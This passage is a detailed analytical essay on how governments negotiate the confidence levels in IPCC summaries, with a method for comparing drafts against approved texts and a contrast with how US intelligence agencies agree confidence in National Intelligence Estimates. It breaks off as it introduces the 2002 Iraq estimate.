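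A huddle agreed on language along these lines. India, which had not taken part, objected in plenary that the underlying report described the link as weak. The authors answered that this description referred to normal sampling bias and the link was still statistically significant. Ecuador, Argentina and Russia backed India's call for deletion, while several European countries and the United States urged the meeting to accept the authors' explanation. After another huddle, the working group approved the sentence with "but the statistical association is weak" at the end.

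The approved sentence kept "medium confidence" but sounds less certain than before. It describes the impact as small, the association as weak and the confidence as medium, and a quick reader may treat all three as reasons to doubt that the effect exists. But "small" concerns only the effect's size, and a weak association can still be well established. If a drug cuts a patient's risk of a disease from 10% to 9%, a large enough trial can show beyond reasonable doubt that the effect is real.

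### Changing the scale

An evidence rating, a confidence level and a probability can all describe the same finding, so delegations also argue over which one to use. In 2021 Saint Kitts and Nevis asked for calibrated language in place of "more than a 50% likelihood". The authors said that the phrase was exactly equivalent to "more likely than not" and that several governments had asked for the number in an earlier round of comments. The 2021 summary uses "more likely than not" for warming of 1.5°C under the lowest emissions scenarios. Six months later Working Group II used "at least a greater than 50% likelihood" in its summary. The probability is the same, but a reader comparing the two summaries could easily think that one had revised it.

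Another way to change the wording is to state the opposite outcome. In the 2021 draft, warming was "extremely likely" to stay below 2°C under the lowest emissions scenario. In the approved paragraph, it is "extremely unlikely" to exceed 2°C. A 95% chance of staying below the limit is a 5% chance of exceeding it, so the finding did not change. During the same negotiation, however, a description of how emissions fall in that scenario moved from the main text to a footnote. China, Saudi Arabia and India had wanted it deleted.

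Delegations sometimes confuse a probability with another quantity. When the Netherlands asked to call greenhouse gases the "dominant" driver of warming in the lower atmosphere, Saudi Arabia objected that the word was not calibrated and that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely", not "very likely". But the 50% was the share of the warming that greenhouse gases had caused, and "very likely" was the chance that their share was at least that large. Other delegations also had trouble with "main driver". At the request of Saudi Arabia and others, the co-chairs had the term defined in a footnote in each section that used it, which made the summary clearer.

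Trinidad and Tobago, supported by the United States, wanted to use the ratings for evidence and agreement to show readers that one estimate of long-term sea level rise had better support than another. The underlying report gave "medium agreement, limited evidence" for the better-supported estimate, a rise of about 2 to 6 metres if warming stays within 2°C. The draft also included a "low confidence" figure of 19 to 22 metres for 5°C of warming. The approved sentence instead applies a single "low confidence" to both figures. The guidance permits this, but the shared rating removes a difference that the chapter had recorded and that matters to island states.

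### Narrowing the claim and splitting it

A confidence level that is too high for one claim may be right for a narrower one. The 2022 draft stated with "very high confidence" that climate change had adversely affected the mental health of people in all regions. Saudi Arabia and India said that the evidence was insufficient. The United States, with Canada, suggested limiting the claim to "assessed" regions, which matched a figure in the summary. The authors accepted this, and the approved text kept "very high confidence". The change corrected a real error, because authors cannot be very confident about regions they have not assessed.

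In 2023, the draft synthesis summary repeated the finding without the limit, and India again asked for the limit to be included. The authors confirmed that the confidence level came from the 2022 report but thought that adding "all assessed regions" would make the sentence unnecessarily complex. India suggested a short footnote instead, and the authors later proposed one, which delegates accepted. India may have had motives besides accuracy, since it had elsewhere asked to remove mental health from a figure, but it was right that the shorter sentence claimed more than the authors had assessed.

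Splitting a claim lets authors give each part the level of certainty that its own evidence supports. In 2021, several countries asked for a mention of ice loss in both Greenland and Antarctica. The authors at first replied that another paragraph covered it. The approved text then treated the two ice sheets separately: human influence had "very likely" contributed to surface melting in Greenland, but there was only limited evidence that it had contributed to ice loss in Antarctica. A single claim about both could not have been more certain than its weaker part. If the chance of a human contribution were 90% for Greenland and 50% for Antarctica, the chance of a contribution to both could not exceed 50%.

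Russia raised a similar problem with a sentence on heat and cold extremes, asking whether "high confidence" applied to the change in these extremes or to the human influence on them. The authors said it applied to the human influence, and that the change itself was "virtually certain". Without that question, a reader might have thought the authors had some doubt that hot extremes were becoming more frequent.

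Russia also used the possibility of public dissent to get a claim split. The 2022 draft said that extreme events had pushed millions of people into "acute food and water insecurity" in several regions, including the Arctic. Russia said this did not describe the Russian Arctic and asked for a qualification or a footnote recording its disagreement. The approved sentence, which Russia accepted, separates acute food insecurity from reduced water security and places the largest impacts in "many locations and/or communities" within the listed regions, which still include the Arctic.

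### Dropping the finding

The clearest case of a graded finding being dropped because delegations could not agree on it is from the 2007 session in Paris. The draft said, in bold type as one of the section's main messages, that the effect of human activities on the Earth's energy balance was "likely" at least five times that of changes in the sun. The UK, France, Germany, New Zealand and others wanted to keep the comparison. China and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete it, arguing that the levels of confidence in the two estimates could not be compared. The United States and others replied that satellites had provided extremely good data on the sun.

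Japan asked a different question: why five times and not ten? The best estimates were 1.6 watts per square metre for human activities and 0.12 for the sun, a ratio of about 13. The authors said that they had chosen five because of the error bars. The ranges in the approved summary show what they meant:

| Human effect (watts per square metre) | Solar effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (best estimate) | 0.12 (best estimate) | 13 |
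| 1.6 (best estimate) | 0.30 (top of range) | 5 |
| 0.6 (bottom of range) | 0.30 (top of range) | 2 |

A ratio of five therefore already allowed for a much stronger sun than the best estimate, and "likely" left room for a lower ratio, so the comparison was about as cautious as it could be while remaining useful. China and Saudi Arabia were right that the two estimates had different uncertainties, but such estimates can be compared if both uncertainties are carried into the result, as the authors had done. A contact group could not resolve the dispute. Late on the last night, Susan Solomon, the working group's co-chair, proposed removing the comparison, and delegates agreed.

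The summary kept both estimates and their ranges, so readers who wanted to know whether the sun might be responsible could still divide one estimate by the other themselves. But it no longer included the authors' own judgment about how far the comparison could be trusted.

Delegations have had less success objecting to findings just because they are low-confidence. In 2021 Saudi Arabia questioned why the summary should include a low-confidence statement about long-term trends in tropical cyclones. Masson-Delmotte answered that the IPCC had included such statements before when they were relevant to policy, and that this one responded to requests to clear up a common misunderstanding. India and Saudi Arabia raised the same objection to the estimates of very high sea level. Germany defended them as relevant to policy, and the authors called them particularly important for some countries. Both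 statements stayed. Policy relevance is a sensible reason to include them, since a government planning a sea wall needs to know about a possible disaster even if the evidence for it is poor.

A finding that disappears from one paragraph during negotiation may have moved to another. Several African countries and small island states argued for more about meteorological drought, a prolonged lack of rain, in one paragraph of a 2021 summary. The authors offered a sentence saying, with "medium confidence", that such drought would increase in more regions than it would decrease. After a long debate, delegates approved the paragraph without any mention of drought, but a paragraph two places earlier had gained a "medium confidence" statement on meteorological drought. Readers therefore need to search the whole summary before concluding that delegates removed a finding.

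### How authors defend a level

The authors' main defence is to trace the sentence to a chapter of the underlying report. IPCC participants call the references at the end of each paragraph the "line of sight". When India said in 2021 that some confidence levels seemed higher than the underlying report warranted, the authors pointed to two footnotes that broke the levels down by region. When Germany wanted to mention tipping points in a headline, they said the underlying report did not support mentioning them there. Delegations use the same test against each other. In 2023 the United States opposed a Chinese proposal on barriers to technology transfer because its line of sight was insufficient.

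A confidence term is harder to trace when a sentence combines several findings. In 2023, Saudi Arabia asked for the source of a "high confidence" statement about the likelihood and impacts of abrupt or irreversible changes. An author explained that it combined high-confidence statements from two working groups. That identifies the sources, but it doesn't establish the confidence level of the combined statement. Two independent findings are less likely to both be right than either one is alone, though the difference is smaller if they rely on much the same evidence. The authors would have to say whether the findings were independent, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not report that anyone asked them.

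Authors can also prepare for objections. At the 2007 session in Paris, lead authors gave short talks on uncertainty and the causes of climate change while delegates worked through the draft. Their factor of five was also a prepared defence, because the best estimate of the human effect was five times even the upper end of the range for the solar effect. In 2021 the authors met after the first plenary discussion of each subsection and wrote revisions before the contact groups began, which gave them time to find wording that met an objection without changing the confidence level.

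Records of earlier rounds also help authors defend their wording. When Saudi Arabia wanted to delete "and above" from a reference to warming of "2°C and above", Masson-Delmotte gave three reasons to keep it: governments had requested the phrase in their final review, the authors confirmed that it reflected the evidence, and Saudi Arabia had already accepted it in the contact group. Saudi Arabia agreed to keep it. The third reason was probably the hardest to dispute, although only the second concerned the science.

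Authors can often reply most effectively by narrowing the claim. In 2023 Denmark, Norway and Germany wanted to add that electricity from solar panels and wind was now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions, but Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this. The authors proposed that keeping emission-intensive systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than changing to low-emission ones, and the Panel approved the sentence. This wording is easy to defend because it is hard to falsify, but for the same reason an energy minister learns little from it. Authors who narrow a claim to keep its confidence level can end up with high confidence in an unimportant finding.

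### When nobody gives way

If delegates cannot agree on wording, the chair can offer to record the objection. Lee tried this in 2023, when Brazil wanted a sentence on transport to recognise biofuels. He asked delegates to approve the text and said the minutes would record Brazil's comment. Brazil called that insufficient, and the authors added a sentence on sustainable biofuels from an earlier approved summary. Brazil had little reason to accept a note in the minutes while it could still hold up the text. But on the final afternoon, when the meeting was two days late and most delegates had gone, Lee approved a page containing a figure on investment that the United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Netherlands had wanted removed, and the United States had its opposition recorded.

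The late hour helped objectors in Brussels but not in 2023. Many delegates from developing countries had left by Saturday night, and those who remained informally agreed not to change the text unless absolutely necessary, because they thought it unfair to add or remove important information in the absence of the countries most affected. When Denmark asked for another change to a headline, both the United States and Saudi Arabia called for the authors' version. Exhausted delegates seem to settle on whichever text needs no further agreement, which was a sentence without its disputed confidence level in Brussels and the authors' draft in 2023.

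Negotiations can also end without any agreed summary. In 2025 governments failed to agree on one for the seventh Global Environment Outlook, the UN Environment Programme's assessment of the state of the environment, and the full report came out that December without it. Readers had the findings with the levels of certainty the scientists had chosen, but governments had not committed to a shared account of the main ones. IPCC authors who refuse a compromise risk the same outcome, as they did in Brussels.

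### Distortion or correction?

These disputes support the view that governments use consensus to make inconvenient findings weaker or vaguer, but they also include delegations asking for stronger wording. The best evidence of weakening is the solar comparison. The authors had allowed for the uncertainty and explained their method, but the finding was dropped because two delegations would not accept it. Germany and Luxembourg, however, asked for more certainty than the authors would state, and Luxembourg got a word that IPCC rules did not require.

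On the other view, approval is a demanding final review by people who will have to use the text. Russia's question about "high confidence" removed an ambiguity, and the limit to assessed regions corrected an overclaim. Delegates in 2021 also had the key to a regional map changed to distinguish low confidence due to limited evidence from low confidence due to limited agreement. A country can use that distinction to tell whether it needs more weather stations or needs scientists to resolve a dispute. In its analysis of the 2023 session, Earth Negotiations Bulletin stresses that the authors "hold the pen" and that governments could not change their findings.

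That is true of what the authors write, but governments still influence what they find worth writing. In most of these cases the confidence level stayed the same, while the claim became narrower or gained a qualification. Comparing only the confidence levels before and after approval would miss these changes. The mental health and conflict sentences would count as unchanged, because they kept their levels of "very high" and "medium" respectively.

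A delegation's motive for requesting a change doesn't determine whether the change is a correction. India had political reasons to dislike the sentence on conflict, but it was also quoting the underlying report. The authors thought the quotation gave the wrong impression, and they had a statistical reason. A reader would have to check what "weak" meant in the chapter to decide who was right.

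## How to tell whether a changed level follows the evidence

A reader can check one disputed sentence against its chapter, but it is harder to find out how often governments change the certainty of findings, and in which direction, because reporters at approval sessions write mostly about the sentences that delegates argued over. The fullest count is in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016), which compares the draft that governments received for final written comments with the approved text for all eight summaries of the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments.

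### What happened to eight summaries

Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518. Passages on sensitive subjects often grew more than the rest. One on global economic impacts, which the press had covered after the draft leaked, went from 113 words to 259. But where governments could not agree, text shrank or disappeared. A section on international cooperation, for example, fell from 677 words to 233. The impacts summary approved in Brussels in 2007 grew least, by 17%, and had the highest ratio of deleted to added words, 0.47. No other summary exceeded 0.33. The Brussels figures imply that the summary lost words equal to about 15% of the draft and gained about 32%.

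A sentence's length is a poor guide to its certainty. Deleting "very high confidence" shortens a sentence by three words, while the 2022 sentence on climate and violent conflict became longer when its claim was weakened.

For the impacts summary that governments approved in 2014, Mach and colleagues also classified every revision by its purpose. They counted 886 revisions. The authors had made 598 of these before the plenary, when they rewrote the draft after receiving governments' written comments, and the other 288 came during the plenary. Mach assigned each revision two purposes from a list of 11, which gives 1,772 entries, including 136 where one purpose was enough and the second entry reads "no secondary purpose". These are the categories most likely to affect how a finding reads:

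| Purpose | Author revisions before the plenary | Plenary revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 242 (20%) | 74 (13%) |
| Scientific rigour | 220 (18%) | 55 (10%) |
| Explanation | 148 (12%) | 80 (14%) |
| Emphasis | 105 (9%) | 69 (12%) |
| Comprehensiveness | 99 (8%) | 88 (15%) |
| Policy relevance | 69 (6%) | 88 (15%) |
| Degree of qualification | 55 (5%) | 34 (6%) |
| Balance | 36 (3%) | 30 (5%) |

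"Degree of qualification" is the category closest to a change in confidence wording. It accounts for only 5% of the entries (89 of 1,772), but each revision has two entries, so the 89 amount to about 10% of all revisions (9% of the authors' and 12% of the plenary's). The difference between the authors and the plenary is too small to mean much. More than 60% of these changes were made before any delegation could refuse a sentence, but after governments had been able to request them in writing.

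The article does not report how many of the 89 revisions made a finding sound more certain and how many less certain. Mach and colleagues defined the category in a supplementary table and published a data file listing every revision with its purposes, so another researcher could still code the direction. Until somebody does, the 34 plenary changes could have consistently weakened the wording, consistently strengthened it, or done some of each. More than 34 plenary changes may have affected certainty, because a coder could reasonably have filed some under emphasis, balance or scientific rigour.

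The classification is also limited to one summary, which Mach and colleagues chose because they knew it best. Three of the four had edited the full report, and one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group. They therefore knew why people had asked for particular changes, which no outsider could learn from the two texts. But people who spent a week getting governments to agree may remember a concession as a clarification. Freeman, who had not edited the report, checked Mach's coding, and they discussed each disagreement until they resolved it. The article gives no figure for how often they disagreed.

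A count also treats all revisions as equal, so a corrected hyphen counts as much as a reworded headline. One deletion like the one in Brussels could matter more than the other 287 plenary revisions together. The study strongly suggests that delegates do not spend most of an approval session bargaining over confidence terms, but it cannot show whether the changes they did make to those terms were right.

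Mach and colleagues write that when cooperation in the plenary breaks down, extensive cuts may distort a summary by reducing its scope and balance. Their two main examples are the 2007 impacts summary and the 2014 summary on limiting climate change, which lost three figures and ten figure panels on emissions.

### What labelled datasets can add

Later researchers have collected confidence levels on a much larger scale. *ClimateX* (2023), by Lacombe and colleagues, is a dataset of 8,094 statements from the three working group reports of the sixth assessment, each with its confidence level, report and page number. Lacombe and colleagues built it to test whether language models could judge the level that IPCC authors had assigned. According to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which reuses the statements, they extracted the text of the published reports,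 split it into sentences and kept those that ended with a confidence level in brackets.

A dataset built this way can show which levels the IPCC uses. "Very low confidence", for example, is so rare in the final reports that Lacombe and colleagues left it out. But the dataset has no drafts and no record of who proposed what. It also omits every sentence whose level a plenary deleted, because the filter kept only sentences with a level. For the same reason, it omits likelihood terms and statements of fact unless a confidence level follows them.

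To tell whether governments raised the confidence levels in a summary, a researcher has to use the page numbers to compare each summary sentence with the chapter sentences behind it. A higher average level in the summary than in the chapters would not show that governments had raised the levels, because drafters choose which findings to include and have good reason to choose well-supported ones.

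Even then, agreement between the chapter and the summary may prove little, because the IPCC changes chapters to match the approved summary. *Acceptance of the Actions Taken at the Twelfth Session* (IPCC, 2022) lists these changes for the 2022 impacts report in 88 entries. One entry replaces a sentence in the Asia chapter that stated with "high confidence" that climatic and other drivers had created water stress in all sub-regions. The new sentence excludes North Asia and has "medium confidence", to match a figure that governments had approved. Other entries make the wording more confident. In a paper on biodiversity hotspots, the IPCC changed "may" to "will" in several places and removed two "low confidence" labels, along with one "high confidence" label.

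### Comparing a draft with the approved text

A better comparison starts with three versions of the summary: the draft sent out for final written comments, the authors' revision of that draft, and the approved text. Without the authors' revision, nobody can tell the authors' changes from the plenary's. About two-thirds of the revisions to the 2014 summary were already in the authors' version.

The next step is to match sentences by what they claim, since delegates move, split and merge them. For each pair, the analyst records the confidence level and the likelihood term separately, along with any symbols that stand for them, and writes "none" where there is none. The analyst then classifies the change as up, down, deleted, added or unchanged, or as a switch from one scale to another, and notes in a separate column whether the claim itself changed. The table also includes sentences with no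 counterpart, because deleting a finding also removes its confidence level.

A reader then has to check each changed level against the chapter as it stood before the session, using the IPCC's list of consistency changes to reverse any later edits that made the chapter match the approved summary. Chapters can also change afterwards for other reasons. For example, the IPCC's dated list of edits to the 2014 impacts report includes one that replaces the last two sentences of a key finding on water resources.

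The last step is to find out who asked for the change. For the 2021 physical science summary, the IPCC's *Final Government Distribution Comments* lists each written comment with its page and line number and the government that sent it. For requests made during a session, the main public source is the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, which doesn't always name the speaker.

### Eight findings from the 2007 summary

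A comparison of the 2007 impacts summary with a leaked draft shows why these steps matter. DeSmogBlog, which campaigned against attempts to play down climate change, set sentences from the draft beside the approved ones in *Taking the Heat out of Global Warming* (2007). It concluded that politicians had insisted on softer wording, for example by having "very likely" replaced with "projected to".

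DeSmogBlog left out an important part of both texts. In the section on future impacts, asterisks after each paragraph gave the level of confidence in the whole statement: three for very high, two for high and one for medium. The asterisks are in the draft that the IPCC has since put online and in the summary that governments approved. With them restored, eight of the findings look like this:

| Finding | Draft | Approved text | Move |
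|---|---|---|---|
| Regional climate changes are affecting many natural systems | Very high confidence | None | Confidence deleted |
| Human-caused warming has influenced many physical and biological systems | High confidence | "Likely" | Switched to the likelihood scale |
| Water stored in glaciers and snow will decline | "Very likely", high confidence | High confidence | Likelihood deleted |
| Heavy rain and snow will become more frequent | "Likely", high confidence | "Very likely", high confidence | Likelihood up |
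| Himalayan glacier melt will increase flooding | "Virtually certain", high confidence | Medium confidence | Likelihood deleted, confidence down |
| North American coasts face growing risks | "Very likely", high confidence | Very high confidence | Likelihood deleted, confidence up |
| Extreme weather will increase impacts | "Very likely", high confidence | "Very likely" | Confidence deleted |
| Australia and New Zealand can adapt substantially | Not in the draft | High confidence | Finding added |

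DeSmogBlog was right that "very likely" often became "projected". This happened to the sentence on glaciers and snow and to seven others in the comparison, but all eight kept the same asterisks. Three of these sentences had three asterisks, which in 2007 stood for at least 9 in 10, the same threshold as "very likely", so they lost almost nothing. The other five had two asterisks, or about 8 in 10, so they did lose information. But their draft wording meant that the authors were about 80% sure that something was at least 90% probable, which few readers can have understood.

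One of the eight pairs is missing from DeSmogBlog's table because of an alignment error. The table puts a draft sentence on water security in Australia and New Zealand beside an approved sentence on fresh water in Asia. In the matching sentence of the IPCC's approved text, these water problems "are projected to intensify by 2030", with the same two asterisks as in the draft. A reader of the table would think that governments had removed the finding.

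The rating for heavy rain rose, and this change is the easiest to explain. A table elsewhere in the same draft already rated more frequent heavy precipitation "very likely", citing the physical science summary, so the draft was inconsistent. The approved text corrected this. It also dropped the claim that such events would become more intense, so the higher term applies to a narrower finding.

For Himalayan glaciers, both measures fell. The draft described increased flooding, rock avalanches and disruption of water supplies as "virtually certain", the strongest likelihood term available, but gave the statement only about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, a combination few authors would defend. The approved sentence sets a period of two to three decades for the effects on water and adds that river flows will then decrease as the glaciers recede. The drop from high to medium could reflect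 the need for a single level to cover all of this, or it could reflect a government's objection.

The sentence on extreme weather kept "very likely", but its claim became much weaker. In the draft, impacts were very likely "to increase". In the approved headline, they are "very likely to change", which would be true even if they became milder.

In the draft, every main headline on observed and future impacts ended with a confidence level in square brackets. None of the approved headlines does, including the one on natural systems, whose "very high confidence" was the subject of the long dispute in Brussels. The deletion may have spread from that headline to the rest for the sake of uniformity, or someone may have decided to drop the brackets for separate reasons. The two texts are compatible with either explanation. The claim about human influence became "likely" in its headline, but the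 paragraph below it still reaches the same conclusion "with high confidence".

DeSmogBlog compared the approved text with the draft sent out for written comments, so some of the softening may be the authors' response to those comments rather than something politicians imposed in Brussels. Field, then a lead author of the North America chapter, described three kinds of pressure to DeSmogBlog. American officials wanted clear scientific support for every point, which he thought appropriate even when it meant losing a strong statement. China and Saudi Arabia tried to edit findings whose likelihood the scientists had done their best to assess, which he called "inappropriate and unjustified". Other governments wanted statements to be as hard-hitting as possible, but he knew of no case where they had added anything new to the text. He still judged the final report true to the science.

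### Judging a single change

Five questions can help determine whether a changed confidence level was a correction or the result of bargaining, but the answer to any one of them can mislead on its own.

**Did anyone cite new evidence or an error?** A delegate who identifies a mistake gives the authors something to check, as happened in 2022 with the limit to "assessed" regions. But a delegation with political reasons will also look for real mistakes and report only the ones that suit it. A good reason can also go unrecorded if the authors accepted it in a huddle. A missing reason in the meeting report is therefore weak evidence of a bargain, unless the dispute was long and the reporters covered it closely.

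A changed confidence level is hard to defend if the underlying chapter doesn't support it. But the chapter's support doesn't prove that the change follows the evidence. Chapters often contain several sentences at different levels, and a negotiator can choose among them. Deleting a level always passes this test, because no new level remains to compare with the chapter. The chapter may also be wrong. In 2010 the IPCC admitted that its 2007 chapter on Asia contained a poorly supported claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

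If the evidence stays the same, a claim cannot warrant more confidence than a narrower claim it includes. A level that rises when a claim is widened, or falls when it is narrowed, therefore needs an explanation. The 2022 change to the Asian chapter narrowed the claim that water stress affected all sub-regions by excluding North Asia, yet lowered its level from high to medium. Anyone with high confidence in the original claim should have been at least as confident in the narrower one. The authors may have reconsidered the evidence for the other sub-regions, but the only reason given in the IPCC's list is the match with the approved figure. The rule works only when one version of the claim clearly includes the other, so it can't be applied to a sentence that delegates widened in one respect and narrowed in another.

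One test is whether the authors would have made the change unasked. Nobody can observe this directly, but the authors' other writing and actions can help answer it. Their own table gave "very likely" for heavy rain, so they would probably have corrected the text if they had noticed the mismatch. In Brussels they protested and asked for a footnote, which showed that they would not have deleted "very high confidence" themselves. Often the evidence is weaker. Authors who have accepted a compromise to save the summary, for example, have reason to say afterwards that they are happy with it. The test also assumes that the authors' first version was better, although review is meant to find the places where it wasn't.

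**Does the direction match the proposer's interest?** A change that serves the proposer's interest is only weak evidence of a bargain, though many readers check for this first. Delegations read the draft looking for errors that hurt them, so their genuine corrections often serve their interests too. A change that goes against the proposer's interest is good evidence of a correction. Suppose 95% of the changes that delegations propose as bargains suit their interests, and 75% of their genuine corrections do too. For a reader who starts at even odds, a match raises the chance of a bargain only to 56%, while a mismatch lowers it to 17%. These percentages are invented, but a mismatch is stronger evidence than a match whenever delegations mostly report the errors that harm them.

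The questions are more reliable together, because a mistake about one of them will seldom produce the same mistake about the others. Three of the 2007 changes show how the answers combine:

| Question | "Very high confidence" deleted for natural systems | Heavy rain raised to "very likely" | Himalayan melt lowered to medium confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence or error cited? | China said only that its scientists disagreed | The draft contradicted its own table | Unknown, but the draft combined two grades that fit badly |
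| Chapter supports it? | A missing level cannot fail | Yes, according to the physical science summary | Requires the chapter as it stood before the session |
| Claim changed? | Slightly wider ("most oceans" instead of "some") | Narrower (frequency only) | Wider (timing and later river flows) |
| Authors would have done it unasked? | No, they protested | Probably | Possibly |
| Suits the proposer? | Probably | Proposer unknown | Proposer unknown |

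The deletion for natural systems looks like a bargain, mainly because the authors opposed it and the objectors gave them nothing to check. The slightly wider claim might have justified a lower level, but nobody is reported to have argued that. The heavy rain change looks like a correction, even though its proposer is unknown. The Himalayan change remains unresolved, but readers can look into it using the drafts of the 2007 impacts report, more than 40,000 review comments and the authors' responses, which are public according to the IPCC web page *Fourth Assessment Report (AR4)*.

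## How intelligence agencies agree on a confidence level

An agency that disagrees with a confidence level in a US intelligence estimate may print its own beside it, so readers can sometimes see which agency disagreed. In an IPCC summary, readers usually cannot tell which government wanted a level changed.

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most formal written judgment that the US intelligence agencies produce together. It usually deals with a question on which the evidence is secret and incomplete, such as whether a foreign government is building a bomb. The Director of National Intelligence, who leads the agencies, issues it. Until 2005, that role belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA.

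### From the first question to the board

The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), the published part of an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, sets out the procedure. The Council is a group of senior analysts who manage estimates for the director. One of them first circulates terms of reference, a short paper that lists the questions, names the drafters and gives a timetable, and the agencies comment on it. One or more analysts then write a draft, which the Council criticises before sending it out.

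Representatives of the agencies then meet and go through the text line by line. They consult their agencies and assign a confidence level to each key judgment (main conclusion). They discuss the quality of the sources with the people who collected the intelligence, and the CIA's clandestine service checks that the draft does not rely on a source it has withdrawn or come to doubt. Finally, the heads of the agencies review the text at the National Intelligence Board, which the director chairs. The process normally takes at least several months.

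IPCC authors assign a confidence level to a finding before any government can reject it, so a reader can compare the approved level with the authors' original. In a US intelligence estimate, agencies agree on the confidence levels in the same meetings where they agree on the text, so there is no separate group of authors whose level counts as the original.

On the other hand, the people in those meetings are analysts, whereas IPCC delegations represent governments that will later negotiate over the findings. President Reagan ordered a review of the estimates process in 1987. The director replied in *Letter to Frank C. Carlucci from William H. Webster* (Webster, 1987) that policymakers could help choose the questions but not the answers, and that they did not attend coordination, the stage at which agencies agree on the text. Choosing the questions still gave them some influence, because an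 office that wanted support for a policy could ask only about its benefits. The officer in charge could therefore add questions, and Webster reports that discussion of the terms almost always widened the paper.

### Whose estimate it is

The estimate and its findings belong to the director. Sherman Kent, who worked from 1950 to 1967 in the CIA office that produced the estimates, calls this by far the most important rule of the system in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (1976). In his account, the other agency chiefs could try to persuade the director, but they could not outvote him even if they all disagreed. He could not make them agree with him, and a chief who remained unpersuaded could print a dissent in a footnote.

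Early on, representatives of three agencies would sometimes agree on a position and claim that, as the majority, they should have the main text and the director's staff should have the footnote. The staff refused because estimates were not decided by vote. Walter Bedell Smith, the director from 1950 to 1953, told the agency chiefs that he was willing to publish an estimate even if all of them dissented, though he did not want to.

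In 1956 that nearly happened. The chiefs and the director's own staff expected any American arms for Israel to provoke a very strong and united Arab reaction. Allen Dulles, then director, saw an even chance of avoiding the worst consequences if the arms were moderate in quantity and mostly defensive. He could have kept the text for himself and left everyone else to dissent. Instead he put the majority's view in one paragraph and his own in the next. (The United States did not send the arms, so nobody found out who was right.)

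Kent thinks the director's power would not have worked without the right to dissent. If agencies had negotiated each text until they all accepted it, controversial estimates would have become "meaningless platitudes". If the director had forced his text on them, they would have rebelled and the joint estimates would have collapsed. An IPCC plenary has no director to force a text through, but it does face the problem of negotiating until everyone accepts:

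| | IPCC summary | US estimate, on Kent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the text | All delegations by consensus, with the authors checking it against the chapters | The director |
| What one determined objector can obtain | A weaker sentence, a deleted level or no sentence | A dissent in its own words |
| What the objector has to do | Keep refusing | State another view under its own name |
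| What the reader sees | One agreed text | The director's text and the disagreements |
| Main danger | Vague or missing findings | A director who is wrong, or who wants a particular answer |

The biggest difference is probably that Kent's rule requires dissenters to state another view. In Brussels, China got "very high confidence" removed after saying little more than that its scientists disagreed. Under Kent's rule, the authors' level would have stayed in the text, and China would have had to explain below it why "high" was better.

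The legal basis for dissent is now weaker than the one Kent describes. In his time, official directives required estimates to carry any substantial dissent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), the National Security Act now requires alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", and the conclusions still represent the director's official position. The Council, which works for the director, therefore decides whether to print a disagreement with him. In 2007 the Council said that it displayed such differences prominently and explained the reasons for them. That year's Iran estimate, for example, showed that the Council and the Energy Department had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its entire nuclear weapons programme.

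### Bargaining that survives the footnote

Agencies with a right to dissent still bargain over the main text, because a footnote is a poor substitute for it. Kent says a footnote was the very last place a representative wanted to be. The best representatives brought typed sheets showing the wording they disliked and their replacement for it. The most trying ones said a paragraph made them uncomfortable but could not say why, and would neither accept it nor dissent.

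The chair had to judge quickly how important each objection was, how stubbornly the representative held to it, and whether he would take it to his chief. The chair preferred to settle small matters in the meeting, but he would not compromise on a point that affected the sense of the paper. He would instead urge the representative to dissent and let the work go on. Kent admits that some crisp wording was still softened to satisfy agencies that might otherwise have dissented. An agency could therefore get a softer sentence by threatening to dissent in a footnote. But this threat is weaker than a threat to block the whole text, because the director can accept the footnote.

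People who ran the process disagree about how much damage the bargaining did. Webster warned against "lowest common denominator" consensus. According to the Congressional Research Service, John McLaughlin, a later deputy director who had been in charge of estimates, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiations watered down judgments. Kent thought that coordination improved many more estimates than it damaged, partly because far-fetched arguments seldom survived joint examination of the evidence. None of them gives a count of changed sentences, as Mach and colleagues did for the IPCC.

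Representatives could agree on a phrase without agreeing on what it meant. An estimate from 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent and a colleague polled the board that had approved it, one member put the odds at about 80 to 20 in favor of an attack, another at 20 to 80, and the rest somewhere between. Kent then drew up a table that matched words to ranges of probability, similar to those US analysts and IPCC authors use now. Vague wording is an attractive compromise because nobody has to change their mind, and a fixed scale makes that kind of compromise harder.

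Like delegations, agencies have interests to protect, though these tend to be their budgets and doctrines. Kent gives several examples. When the US Air Force wanted money for a nuclear-powered aircraft, it dissented from any suggestion that the Soviet Union had little enthusiasm for such a project. Naval intelligence would not accept that North Vietnam could move supplies south in small boats close to the shore, because stopping those boats was the US Navy's job. The Army, which wanted a large ground force, dissented from an estimate that a conventional war with the Soviet Union would probably turn nuclear.

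Kent does not attribute all of this to selfishness. The Army's officers had spent their careers equating a strong army with national security, and they believed what they wrote. Kent also recalls no dispute in which one side had information the other lacked. The two sides disagreed about how to judge the evidence, and a coin toss would have settled some of the disputes just as well.

When readers know which agency dissented, they can allow for its interests. Footnotes at first gave only the dissenter's office. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked who a "nameless dissenter" from one of the military services was, and the director, William Raborn, then ordered that footnotes also give the dissenter's name. Saudi Arabia's proposal in Bangkok would have made the IPCC's record less specific by leaving out speakers' countries.

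The rule also discouraged agencies from lobbying in private. During a briefing on Soviet forces, an Air Force general told President Eisenhower that he disagreed with a finding. Eisenhower asked whether the estimate had a footnote saying so. It did not, so he sent the paper back to the agencies. No other agency supported the general's view, and it went into a footnote.

### Iraq, 2002: high confidence and a wrong answer

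In September 2002, as the United States debated war with Iraq, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons. The agencies delivered it in about four weeks. They had never before produced a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to the subject, and their last full joint assessment was from December 2000, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report. The estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), came with a list of confidence levels that included these:

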